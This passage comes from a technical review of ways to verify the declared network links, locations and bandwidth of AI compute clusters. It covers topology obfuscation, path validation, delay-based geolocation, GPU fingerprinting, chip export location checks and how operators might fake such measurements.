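RoTO, the 2025 scheme, assumes a less powerful defender and a more flexible prober than earlier defences did. Those defences assumed that the defender recognises every probe and that the prober uses one known method of inference. In RoTO, the prober needs only ordinary connectivity and may choose among many methods, including neural networks. The defender knows the true tree and its link delays but misses some probes and can't control delays exactly. RoTO uses machine learning to choose changes in delay that mislead a range of simulated probers, with a penalty for large changes.

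Du and colleagues also derive a limit on what any prober can achieve, using Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

P(success) ≤ (I(A; X*) + 1) / log₂ N

P(success) is the probability of recovering the whole tree exactly. X* is what the prober observes after the defender's changes and ordinary network noise. I(A; X*) is the mutual information, the number of bits those observations provide about the tree. N is the number of trees possible at the start, all equally likely.

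With ten destinations and routes that always split in two, there are 34,459,425 possible trees, and log₂ N is about 25. If the distorted delays reveal only 5 bits, the chance of success is at most 6/25, or 24%, whatever algorithm the prober uses. If they reveal 24 bits or more, the limit is 100%, which gives the defender no protection.

Two limits on the bound make it less discouraging for a verifier. The mutual information is hard to calculate for a real network, and RoTO instead maximises the expected error in the prober's map, so an operator using it gets no guaranteed figure. The bound also concerns exact recovery from millions of equally likely trees, whereas a verifier starts with a declared tree and may need to find only one contradiction.

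#### What RoTO achieved

Du and colleagues compared RoTO with four earlier defences on two simulated networks, using four inference methods. In the abstract they report average improvements of 34% in structural similarity and 42.6% in link distance. Their detailed results don't support the 34% figure. Structural similarity compares summary statistics such as the number of nodes and links, and a lower score means a better defence. RoTO's scores were only 1% to 4% lower than Proto's, the weakest rival. One of the differences is 3.4%, so the 34% may be a misplaced decimal point.

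Link distance is more relevant to a declaration. It is the share of all links in the true map and the prober's map that appear in only one of the two. The 42.6% is RoTO's gain over Proto against one inference method on the smaller network. RoTO's gains over the best rival in each test ranged from 0.6% to 17%.

The absolute scores matter more to a verifier than the gains. With RoTO running, link distance was between 0.34 and 0.40, so the two maps shared roughly 60% to 66% of the links that appeared in either. The prober still recovered much of the network, but a map with that many errors can't establish whether a particular link exists.

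These results may not carry over to a real cluster. The theory covers only trees, and Du and colleagues simulated all the probers and networks. They describe the smaller network as a tree, but it has 25 nodes and 40 links, and a tree with 25 nodes has 24 links. Presumably they used the routes from a single source, which do form a tree. They gave each link a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds, whereas light crosses 200 metres of optical fibre in about one microsecond. They acknowledge that RoTO gained less against one of the neural-network methods, and that their training can't cover every prober.

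RoTO succeeds if the prober ends up with any wrong map, but a dishonest operator with an undeclared link needs a wrong map that agrees with the declaration. Proto and ChameleonNet, two rivals of RoTO, are closer to this because they start from a chosen false map and produce delays to match it. Measured delays that agree with the declaration are therefore weak evidence of honesty. Disagreement is stronger evidence that something is wrong, though an ordinary security measure could also cause it. Operators can manipulate delays in a similar way when a verifier uses them to locate an endpoint.

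### Probes that look like ordinary traffic

An operator that can recognise the probes can easily change the measured delays, because it has to slow only the probes. Avramopoulos and Rexford's stealth probing makes the probes look like the rest of the traffic.

Two routers at the ends of a path share a secret and use it to set up an encrypted tunnel that carries both data and probes. In the active version, the sender pads its pings to the same sizes as data packets and sends them at irregular intervals. The passive version uses ordinary data packets as probes. Both ends run the same short calculation on every packet, and the far end has to acknowledge any packet whose result falls below an agreed value.

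An adversary on the network path can't tell which packets are probes. If 1% of packets are probes and the adversary drops 500 packets, the chance that none was a probe is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Only the two ends need the secret, and the routers between them need no new software. The main added work is encryption at each end, which many commercial routers can do at full speed. The ends can check whether packets arrive intact and on time, but not which route they took. Avramopoulos and Rexford chose not to prevent packets from taking the wrong route and instead relied on encryption to limit the harm.

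A verifier could run the two ends itself, for example in rented jobs at two clusters. The operator couldn't tell probes from data inside the tunnel, but if it knew which job was the verifier's, it could slow the entire tunnel. This method therefore works only if the verifier's job looks like any other customer's, so the verifier might have to rent the machines through somebody else.

### Routers that mark the packets they handle

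Another approach gives routers cryptographic keys so that the verifier can check which of them handled a packet. Padmanabhan and Simon proposed one such scheme, secure traceroute, in 2002. The sender marks some packets as probes with secret identifiers that only routers knowing the secret can recognize, and those routers respond. A valid response proves that somebody with the right key received the packet. However, every router on the route has to support the scheme and share keys with others. Avramopoulos and Rexford add that secure traceroute may miss an attack on a small part of the traffic.

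In path validation, the sender chooses a route, each router on it adds a cryptographic mark to the packet, and the receiver checks the marks. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2018) write in *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* that the sender, the receiver and the routers all need shared keys, and that the routers need new packet-processing logic. The marks also make every packet longer, although Bu and colleagues consider this a minor drawback.

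Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SRv6 Path Verification*, propose a version for SRv6, a system in which each packet carries a list of routers it must visit. Each router combines the previous mark with the packet's current destination address and its own key:

mark(n) = F(key(n), mark(n − 1) + address), with mark(0) = 0

F is a function that nobody can compute without the key. For a route through four routers, router 1 makes the first mark, router 2 uses it to make the second, and so on. The last mark depends on all four keys, so if the packet skips router 3, that mark is wrong and router 4 can discard the packet. Yang and colleagues issued a further revision in June 2026, but it is still a proposal by individuals, not an agreed standard.

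Having routers mark the packets they forward protects an operator against outsiders who inject packets or change their routes, but it doesn't protect a verifier against the operator. Yang and colleagues note that the network's own control software can calculate the correct marks in advance, so the operator can also calculate them for a packet that went somewhere else. Antoine raised a smaller version of this problem in 2025 in *Seeking feedback on the SRv6 Path Verification draft*. If all the routers use one key, two cooperating routers can pass a packet directly between themselves and fill in the marks of the routers they skipped. Giving each router its own key prevents this only if no single party holds all the keys.

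A verifier would therefore have to control the keys, perhaps by keeping them in tamper-resistant chips inside the routers, in which case the proof would be only as reliable as the chips.

Some newer schemes tolerate a few dishonest devices by taking a majority vote. In *Lacan* (2026), a system for anonymous networks, the verifier asks every node on a claimed path whether it handled a packet and accepts the majority's answer. This works when the nodes have different owners, but in a cluster one operator owns them all and can make the majority give any answer.

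Path validation could still help an honest operator that wants to keep its network map private. *Topology-Hiding Path Validation for Large-Scale Quantum Key Distribution Networks* (2026) describes a way to prove that a route met agreed conditions without revealing the route. It was designed for networks that distribute encryption keys using quantum physics, but could apply elsewhere. The proof grows with each hop, so the method suits short routes or long-lived connections.

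In *Certifying Hidden Paths*, Colombo, Cozzolino and colleagues (2026) certify each node and link separately, so the operator can prove that a route meeting given conditions exists between two endpoints without revealing the route. A verifier could use this to test whether the declared links are real, but not whether the operator has undeclared ones.

### Why proof of one path is not evidence against another

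Suppose the declared route, P, passes through routers A, B and C. The verifier holds the routers' keys in chips that the operator can't open. The operator also has an undeclared route, Q, a cable from one of the servers to another building. The verifier sends a packet along P, and it arrives with a valid mark from each router.

Data on Q never passes through A, B or C, so it has no effect on the marks. The verifier receives exactly the same packet whether or not Q exists:

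P(valid marks | Q exists) = P(valid marks | Q does not exist)

By Bayes' rule, a test result that is equally likely with or without a hidden link can't change the odds that one exists. A verifier who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden link before the test should still think so afterwards, even if the test is repeated a million times. The same reasoning limits other ways of testing the claim that the declared links are complete.

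Valid marks on a packet don't show whether it was also copied. A compromised router could send a copy elsewhere and forward the original as usual. The copy needs no marks because nobody will check it.

The engineers working on these systems acknowledge the limit. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, proposed combining marks on packets with signed statements by routers about their identity and software (attestation). One of its examples was a Swiss bank whose data must stay in Switzerland, although the shortest route between Sion and Geneva crosses France. Minutes of a March 2025 meeting include the answer that the method can attest only that a packet passed through a node: "Cannot prove that it does not go through other nodes" (IETF, 2025).

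Liu, Iannone and colleagues (2024), in *NASR Use Case and Requirements*, excluded "proof of non-transit" from the project. They say non-transit can't be proved directly, only inferred from trust in the devices. If devices A, B and C are perfectly secure and do only what they should, a packet that passed through all three didn't also pass through X. The inference weakens as the devices become less secure. One of their use cases is a company that sends private data to a rented AI training centre and wants proof that the data stayed on the agreed line. Even a perfect solution would cover only the company's own packets, not the centre's other connections.

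The proposal didn't win enough support at the March 2025 meeting, where 34 people agreed with the proposed charter for a working group and 57 disagreed. Opinion was closer on whether the problem could be solved, with 47 saying yes and 52 no. The IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* page lists the effort as concluded in May 2025.

Alibi routing, which Bu and colleagues treat as a variant of path validation, can show that a packet avoided a forbidden region. It sends the packet through a trusted machine far from the region. If the packet arrives too soon to have visited both places, it can't have entered the region. The proof covers only that packet, and a copy could still have gone there.

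Thimmaraju and colleagues propose a method that can detect copied packets. Switches report secretly chosen samples of the packets they handle, and a controller reconstructs the routes. If a switch reports a packet that should never have reached it, something has copied or rerouted that packet. The method requires a trusted controller, few dishonest switches, and an honest switch on the unexpected route, so it would miss packets sent over an operator's private cable, which has no honest switch on it.

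### Detecting a device inserted into a known link

A verifier who has already inspected a link may want to know whether anyone has changed it since. In *See Like a Bat*, Mirsky, Kalbo and colleagues describe Vesper, a program they built to detect when an intruder has inserted a device into a local network to intercept traffic.

Vesper sends a rapid burst of 1,023 pings, switching randomly between the smallest and largest possible packets. Every switch and network card on the way handles the burst slightly differently. From the replies, Vesper calculates three quantities: how strongly the delays respond to the changes in packet size, the average round-trip time of the largest packets, and the spread of the gaps between replies. It compares these with a baseline learned from the same link. Because the pattern changes every time, an intruder can't simply replay old replies.

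Mirsky and colleagues ran 21 tests, some on an office network with 379 machines. Vesper scored above 0.99 in every test, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. At a fixed alarm level, it caught at least 98.9% of the attacks across four or more switches in the office network, but only 65% when they replaced one particular switch with a different model. When the inserted device tried to evade detection, Vesper caught 87%. False alarms were below 1% in every test, and averaging over a minute removed them.

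No one needs keys, and the target only has to answer pings. The verifier does need a computer on the same local network, because Vesper doesn't work across routers. The bursts also use a fair amount of bandwidth. Mirsky and colleagues put it at about 810 kilobits per second, but their formula gives kilobytes:

1,023 packets × 792 bytes on average = 810,216 bytes per second, or about 6.5 Mb/s

That is more than six times the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest between pods, so a verifier would have to use shorter or less frequent bursts on such a link.

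Vesper detects changes to a link that it assumes was clean at the start. A device that was already there becomes part of the baseline. Someone would therefore have to inspect the link before Vesper's learning period, which lasts between a few seconds and about a minute. Mirsky and colleagues also exclude passive taps, which copy traffic without delaying it.

Ordinary repairs could trigger alarms, because Vesper can detect when a switch is replaced by an identical one and, on many switches, even when a cable is moved to another port. Parts fail often in a large cluster, and the operator would have to report each repair so that the verifier could inspect the link again before learning a new baseline. But a new cable from the same server to another building would probably leave the echoes on the old link unchanged, so Vesper would raise no alarm.

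## What does response time prove about where an endpoint is and what answers?

An operator may declare that an endpoint is in a data centre near Frankfurt, or that a link ends at a building in Lyon. Traceroute can't confirm either, because the operator's equipment generates the replies behind the last lines of the output. Response time is better evidence, because no signal travels faster than light. If a machine returns a fresh random number within a millisecond, it must be close to the server that sent the number. It is harder to establish which machine replied and whether the cluster is in the same place.

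### From milliseconds to kilometres

The verifier needs landmarks, which are servers at known positions, and measures the round-trip time (RTT) between each landmark and the endpoint. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, test this method on rented GPUs. They convert the time into a maximum distance:

r = ½ · RTT · κc

- r is the greatest possible distance between the landmark and the endpoint.
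- RTT is the shortest round-trip time that the landmark recorded. The formula halves it because the probe has to go there and back.
- c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.
- κ (kappa) is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. In glass fibre it is about 2/3.

For a round trip of 1 ms:

r = ½ × 1 × ⅔ × 300 = 100 km

If a landmark receives a response within one millisecond, the endpoint must be within 100 km of it. Each further millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

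A second landmark narrows the area. If landmarks A and B are 150 km apart and both measure 1 ms, the endpoint must be inside both discs, which overlap in a lens about 50 km wide and 132 km long. If the operator declared a site 130 km from A, the declaration is wrong, whatever any other landmark measures.

Setting κ to 2/3 is safe only if the signal travels only through optical fibre. Radio waves cross air at almost the full speed of light, so an operator with a chain of microwave towers could be up to 150 km away and still reply within 1 ms. A verifier who suspects a well-equipped operator should set κ to 1 and accept the larger disc of possible locations.

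Many location services estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of using a strict bound. Typical speeds are lower than the speed of light in fibre because cables seldom run straight and routers add delay. Abdou (2015), in *Internet Location Verification*, cites a common estimate of 4/9 of the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, a 10 ms round trip suggests a distance of 667 km, while the fibre bound allows 1,000 km. An operator who rents a direct private fibre could therefore be 1,000 km away but appear to be 667 km away. O'Gara and colleagues consider artificially fast replies like this more worrying than slow ones. The strict bound is less precise, but it still holds when the operator uses a direct fibre.

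### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A reply can be slow because the endpoint is far away, the network is congested, the route is indirect, or a router gives pings low priority. The operator can also delay the reply deliberately. A 30 ms round trip is consistent with any distance from zero to 3,000 km, so response time can show that an endpoint is near a landmark but not that it is far from one.

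This affects how a verifier should phrase the test. A verifier can check that an endpoint is near Frankfurt from a landmark in Frankfurt, but can check that it is not in country X only by finding a landmark elsewhere that gets a reply fast enough to exclude X. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could fail any endpoint whose replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden location. The operator then has no reason to add delay. But an honest operator with no landmark nearby would fail too, so the verifier has to build enough landmarks before applying such a rule.

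### How a machine can fake a fast reply

Alpay and Alpay state that a dishonest host can lengthen the round-trip time but can't reduce it below the true travel time. This is correct only if the host can't change the recorded sending time or reply before the probe arrives. Abdou found that common measurement tools allow one or the other because they can't check the integrity of a reply.

Several versions of ping write the sending time into the packet and read it back from the reply. The target is supposed to return the data unchanged, but nothing enforces this. If the true round trip takes 30 ms and the target adds 25 ms to the timestamp before returning it, the sender calculates a round trip of 5 ms. The radius of the disc of possible locations then shrinks from 3,000 km to 500 km, and the target may be outside it.

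Other tools keep the sending time in their own memory, which prevents that trick, but they number their probes in order and send them at regular intervals. The target can ignore the first few, work out the interval, and then send each reply shortly before the matching request arrives. Traceroute's default probes have the same weakness, because the target can predict the parts of the packet that its error message must quote.

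Abdou modelled attackers who used these tricks against three published location methods. Some moved their apparent position by more than 15,000 km, and some appeared within 100 km of their chosen location. In one example, the attacker aimed for a point 15,092 km away and missed by 71 km.

A verifier can easily prevent both tricks. It stores the sending time itself, puts a new, long random number in every probe, and counts only replies that return the number. The target can't return the number before receiving it. If the reply also has a valid signature, something with access to the signing key sent it, and a short round trip then shows that the responder is nearby.

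### Checking a claimed location with three verifiers

Abdou's own method, Client Presence Verification, tests whether a machine is inside a triangle of three verifying servers. It uses one-way delays because the two directions of an internet path often differ, and the faster direction is a better guide to distance. One-way delays normally require a reliable clock at both ends, and the machine under test may lie about its clock. Abdou avoids this by using only the verifiers' clocks, which are synchronized with each other:

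1. Verifier 1 signs a timestamp and sends it to the machine, which forwards it to verifier 2. The time between sending and arrival is the delay from verifier 1 to the machine plus the delay from the machine to verifier 2.
2. The verifiers repeat this for every pair, in both directions, and keep the smaller sum for each pair.
3. They solve for the three separate delays. If the sums are a + b = 7, a + c = 8 and b + c = 9 ms, then a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5.
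4. They treat delays as lengths and calculate four areas: the triangle between the verifiers, and the three triangles that the machine forms with each pair of verifiers.
5. If the machine is inside the large triangle, the three smaller ones fill it exactly. If it is outside, their areas add up to more.

For example, three verifiers that are each 10 ms apart form a triangle with an area of 43.3. A machine at the centre is 5.77 ms from each verifier and forms three smaller triangles with the verifiers, each with an area of 14.4, which add up to 43.3. A machine outside, 10 ms from two of the verifiers and 17.3 ms from the third, forms three triangles of 43.3 each. The total is 130, so the verifiers reject the claim.

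Real delays never match exactly, so the verifiers allow some tolerance, repeat the measurement many times, and accept the claim if enough rounds pass. A round counts against the machine if its delays can't form a triangle.

The machine can't forge a signed timestamp, so it can't deliver one early. It can delay one, which can lower one of the calculated values. If b + c rises from 9 to 13 ms, the calculated value of a falls from 3 to 1 ms, but b and c rise to 6 and 7 ms. Abdou proves that a machine outside the triangle can't make itself appear to be inside by adding delay.

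Abdou tested the method with 80 research computers in the United States and Canada, which gave 34 triangles and 2,447 trials. The verifiers wrongly rejected 12.3% of the machines inside a triangle and wrongly accepted 9% of those outside. Most errors came from machines close to a side. After Abdou excluded inside machines whose distance from the nearest side was less than a tenth of that side's length, the rates fell to 2% and 1.1%. Ten to twenty rounds, which took one to two minutes, were enough for this accuracy.

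These error rates probably understate how often the method would fail against a hostile operator. The outside machines ran the normal software and only claimed a false position, so the trials measured the effect of network noise but did not test resistance to attack. Abdou also set each triangle's tolerance using the same data that produced the error rates. The smallest triangle covered about 32,000 km², roughly the size of Maryland, so the method could help confirm which country or region an endpoint is in, but not which building.

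### A nearby front for a distant cluster

Suppose the operator declares an endpoint in Frankfurt, but the cluster is 2,000 km away. The operator puts a small server in Frankfurt and gives it the declared address. This server can handle the verifier's probes in two ways.

The front machine in Frankfurt can relay each probe to the cluster and return the cluster's answer. That adds at least 20 ms over fibre, so a landmark in Frankfurt never gets the fast reply expected from an endpoint in the city. If the front machine instead answers by itself, it can reply in half a millisecond and pass the test, which correctly shows only that there is a machine in Frankfurt.

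Client Presence Verification still works when a client uses an ordinary relay, such as a commercial service that hides a customer's address. The relay forwards the timestamps with the rest of the traffic, so the measured delays include the whole trip. Abdou acknowledges that a custom-built relay could recognize the timestamps and handle them itself. The proposed defence makes each client solve computational puzzles, so one relay can help only a limited number of clients before the verifiers detect it. An operator who uses a private relay for a single cluster would probably stay below that limit.

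#### Distance bounding

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Stefan Brands and David Chaum, 1994) describes a stronger cryptographic test, in which the reply depends on a secret but requires so little calculation that it hardly affects the timing.

1. The device chooses a list of random bits and commits to them cryptographically, so it can't change them later.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The device combines it with the next bit on its list and replies at once. The verifier times the exchange and repeats it many times.
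3. The device reveals its list and signs a record of all the exchanges. The verifier checks the signature and every answer.

A front without access to the list has to guess each bit or wait for the distant device. The chance of guessing 30 bits correctly is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the answers are correct and fast, something nearby had the list.

A fast response shows only that something nearby answered, which may not be the device that signs the record. The distant device could give its list to the nearby front before the timed exchanges begin, then sign the record afterwards. If the operator can also copy the signing key to the front, the front doesn't need the distant device.

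#### Why more landmarks don't solve the problem

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) proves that landmarks cannot establish a device's exact position by questioning it if cooperating cheaters can copy every secret and message. More landmarks, cleverer questions or stronger encryption don't help.

In the simplest case, a signal takes 2 ms to travel between two verifiers, and the device is supposedly halfway between them. At time zero, each verifier sends half of a question. A device that is actually at the midpoint would receive both halves at 1 ms, and its answer would reach both verifiers at 2 ms.

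Now leave the midpoint empty and put one cheat 0.6 ms from each verifier. The cheats are 0.8 ms apart.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Each verifier sends its half of the question |
| 0.6 ms | Each cheat receives the nearer verifier's half and sends a copy to the other cheat |
| 1.4 ms | Both cheats have both halves and calculate the answer |
| 2.0 ms | Each verifier receives the correct answer, exactly on time |

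The verifiers can't distinguish this from an honest device at the midpoint. Chandran and colleagues show that the same approach defeats any number of verifiers in three dimensions. They also describe an exception in which the verifiers can succeed by sending bursts of data so large that the cheats can't store them or pass on enough of them.

The theorem covers the case where no device is at the claimed position. An operator who can put a small server in the declared building doesn't need such an elaborate attack. The theorem matters more where inspectors can search the building for such a server, because the operator could then place machines outside it instead. Both methods work because the operator can copy the secret, so researchers want the reply to depend on something that only one physical chip can produce.

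### Replies that identify the chip

The usual approach is to store a private key inside each chip. A landmark sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the landmark checks the signature and how long the reply took. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the key could load it onto another chip in a permitted place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a realistic threat because Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They mention ion beams and laser microscopes as possible tools for extracting a key.

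Their alternative is to identify the chip by small manufacturing differences, which are much harder to copy than a number. Two 2026 studies test ways to measure these differences with ordinary software.

#### Memory delays as a fingerprint

Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that any customer can run in a rented job. A GPU contains many processing blocks (Nvidia's B200 has 148), and the program measures how long each block takes to read from different regions of memory. Blocks closer to a region usually get their data sooner, so the resulting table of delays reflects the chip's internal layout.

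The table was very stable on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. Across 358 measurements over six hours at full load, a block typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, while an average read takes about 350. The program could also distinguish types of chip. On a B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, a read from the other piece took 30 cycles longer. The older V100 showed no such division.

The evidence for identifying an individual chip is much weaker. The program matched every block to the right GPU, but Alpay and Alpay compared only two, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of blocks. A verifier would need to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

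They then tested where the rented machines were, mainly with RIPE Atlas, a network of small measurement devices that people around the world host at registered positions:

| Machine | Landmarks that gave a result | Radius of the smallest disc | Reported position | Reported decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
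| Machine claimed to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent with Sofia | 9 of 11 |

The decoys are false locations that the measurements should rule out. The B200's fastest round trip took 0.79 ms, which gives the radius of 79 km. One of the 169 devices recorded an impossibly short time for its registered position, presumably because the registration was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded that device because its measurement disagreed with the rest.

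The smallest disc has a radius of 79 km, so two points in it can be up to 158 km apart, and the 44 km figure can't come from that disc alone. Other discs may have narrowed the area, or 44 km may be the distance from a best estimate to the claimed site. The 79 km radius is safer to rely on.

The Sofia result came from ordinary pings between the machine and 48 possible landmarks, of which 30 gave a measurement. Even the smallest disc included Reykjavik, so the test wrongly accepted that city. Alpay and Alpay needed other evidence to exclude Iceland, such as the fact that a Bulgarian company runs the network. Their score also seems to include a counting error. They list nine rejected cities plus Reykjavik and Sofia itself, so the test rejected nine of ten decoys. Each rejected city was more than 3,000 km outside at least one disc, so even a rough measurement could exclude it.

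A cluster's location is therefore easiest to check when landmarks are close to it, but a government that is hiding something may not want them nearby.

#### Races between processing blocks

To fingerprint a GPU, Tee and Happel's program has many processing blocks try to add one to the same counter at the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. The order varies between GPUs because of small physical differences.

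If the race were always the same, the operator could save the fingerprint and replay it. The verifier therefore sends a seed, a random number that determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits before starting. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before each chip is sold, somebody has to run many secret seeds on it and store the fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends the chip an unused seed and compares the fingerprint it returns with the stored one.

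The test ran each of two seeds ten times on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as the later check. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. This test is much more relevant to a cluster than Alpay and Alpay's comparison because its chips were all the same model.

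Even so, 24 GPUs is very few compared with a cluster of 100,000, where close matches would be more common. Tee and Happel don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, ageing and changes in temperature. They also haven't ruled out that an operator could simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers.

### Can a fingerprint that takes seconds confirm a reply timed in milliseconds?

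Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint solves the relay problem because a front can't reproduce the distant chip's delays. Their certificate combines the fingerprint and the location measurements using cryptographic hashes, so nobody can change one part later without detection. But this doesn't prove that the same machine produced both. The rest of this subsection is an inference from the two designs and their run times, and neither study tested it.

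In the B200 test, the landmarks timed the machine's answers on an open network port. Ordinary network software can answer without involving the GPU. Measuring the fingerprint is a separate job that takes about 2.5 seconds. A front at the claimed site could answer the landmarks while a GPU 2,000 km away runs the fingerprint program and sends back the results. Both measurements would be genuine and the hashes would preserve them, so the certificate shows that the two results belong to one record but doesn't show that they came from the same place.

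Tee and Happel's design does connect them, because the verifier times the fingerprint itself:

total time = time to calculate the fingerprint + round-trip time

The difficulty is the size of the first term. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. To place the chip within 100 km, the verifier has to detect a difference of 1 ms in 2,900, so it must know the calculation time to about 0.03%. Tee and Happel warn that an operator could hide extra distance in uneven run times, or make up for it by running the chip faster than normal. The possible gain is large:

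| Reduction in run time | Time saved | Extra distance it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km |

Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart, so an operator who made the program 7% faster could put the chip almost anywhere if the cable were direct enough. At present, the fingerprint helps identify which chip did the calculation but provides hardly any evidence of its location.

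The chip could do the slow identity proof first and then use a temporary key for quick replies, but this doesn't help by itself, because the operator could send the key to the front between the two steps.

A more promising approach is to break the calculation into short pieces, with a new seed for each. If a piece took 5 ms, a 1% speed-up would save only 0.05 ms, enough to hide 5 km of distance. A relay to a cluster 2,000 km away would still add 20 ms to every reply, which the verifier could easily detect. Tee and Happel's program already consists of many repeated races, so splitting it up seems possible in principle. But shorter pieces reveal less about the chip, and somebody would have to test whether they are still enough to identify it.

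### What delays can show about connections

Location checks mainly help test the endpoint claim and the stated far ends of links. If an endpoint declared to be in Frankfurt never gives a fast authenticated reply to a landmark there, the verifier has good reason to ask for an inspection. A front that has to fetch every answer from elsewhere must have a connection to that other place. That connection may run over the declared uplink, so finding a front doesn't prove there is an undeclared link.

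A fast reply can sometimes expose an undeclared link. Suppose clusters A and B are 100 km apart, and the operator declares that they are connected only through an exchange 900 km from each. Data would have to travel 1,800 km each way, so the round trip should take at least 18 ms over fibre, or 12 ms by radio. If a machine in A sends B a random number and gets it back in 2 ms, a shorter path must exist. This test could reveal a forgotten cable between two buildings.

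An operator who wants to hide the cable can configure the routers to keep probes off it, or delay each reply by another 16 ms. Delaying replies is the same kind of manipulation that misleads a delay-based map.

A location check can expose a front, but like tomography, it cannot detect a second cable that the probes never cross, because that cable does not change the measured delays.

### Location checks on exported chips

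Governments are interested in these methods mainly because of chip smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that a software-only system based on delays looked feasible and fairly cheap. It would be less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year. They report that a basic version has already worked on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They rate the method as highly effective, but acknowledge that an operator could distort the timing with fast private fibre or take control of a landmark. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries with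 a high risk of smuggling, and a registry of where each chip should be.

The method also works only while the chip is installed and online, so it can't track chips during shipping or storage. Some security-conscious operators would rather keep their chips off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem. A location check may require an outside connection that the cluster otherwise wouldn't have, and the operator would have to declare it.

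Under political pressure, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that some AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, the proposed US law on the subject, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The version that Avellar and Grunewald describe would require location verification on exported advanced chips but leaves the technique open, as long as it is "feasible and appropriate". Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces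 new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed Foster's account.

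By November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final version. Both houses still have to pass that bill, though Congress has passed one every year for the past half century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

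The Act may not lead to delay-based checks everywhere. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and Infobae lists site inspections and sworn company statements as other ways to comply. A September report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that having chips send a location signal was the cheapest option. The Act would not allow anyone to switch off a smuggled chip after finding it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting.

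## Can a bandwidth test show that a link is no faster than declared?

A bandwidth test can expose a link that is faster than declared, but it can't prove that a link is no faster, because an operator with equipment on the link can slow the test down. Most research on secure bandwidth measurement tries to stop people from overstating their speed, but an operator under an interconnect limit has a reason to understate it.

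### Two ways to measure speed

A link's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry data. Its available bandwidth is the part of that capacity that other traffic leaves free. A 1 Gb/s link carrying 300 Mb/s of traffic has an available bandwidth of 700 Mb/s. Capacity matters more for an interconnect limit because the operator can clear other traffic off a link at any time.

The obvious method is for the verifier to flood the link with data and divide the amount that arrives by the time taken, so 1.25 GB in ten seconds means 1 Gb/s. On a busy link, this measures only the available bandwidth. The verifier also relies on the far end to report how much arrived, and a dishonest operator can acknowledge data it never received or discard some that it did.

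The packet-pair method needs much less data. The verifier sends two large packets back to back. At the slowest link on the path (the bottleneck), the second packet has to wait while the first one crosses, which leaves a gap between them:

B = S / Δ

B is the bottleneck's capacity, S is the size of a packet and Δ is the gap. With packets of 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, a gap of 12 microseconds means a capacity of 1 Gb/s.

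The verifier usually has no clock at the far end, so it measures the gap between the two replies, and the operator decides when to send those. Karame, Gubler and Čapkun (2009), in *On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques*, calculate how long the operator has to hold back the second reply to make a link look slower:

extra delay = S × (1/claimed speed − 1/true speed)

A delay of only 1.08 ms can make a 100 Mb/s link look like a 10 Mb/s link. Karame and colleagues tried this between machines in Switzerland, Germany and Illinois, and the false results were almost statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Ordinary traffic-shaping software, which limits a machine's data rate, had the same effect, so the trick requires no special skill.

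An operator can also make a link look faster by waiting for both packets and then sending two small replies close together. The verifier can prevent this by demanding large replies, which have to queue at the bottleneck on the way back. This stops the operator from overstating its sending speed, but not from understating it. Karame and colleagues consider it "hard, if not impossible" for a remote verifier to rule out deliberate delay.

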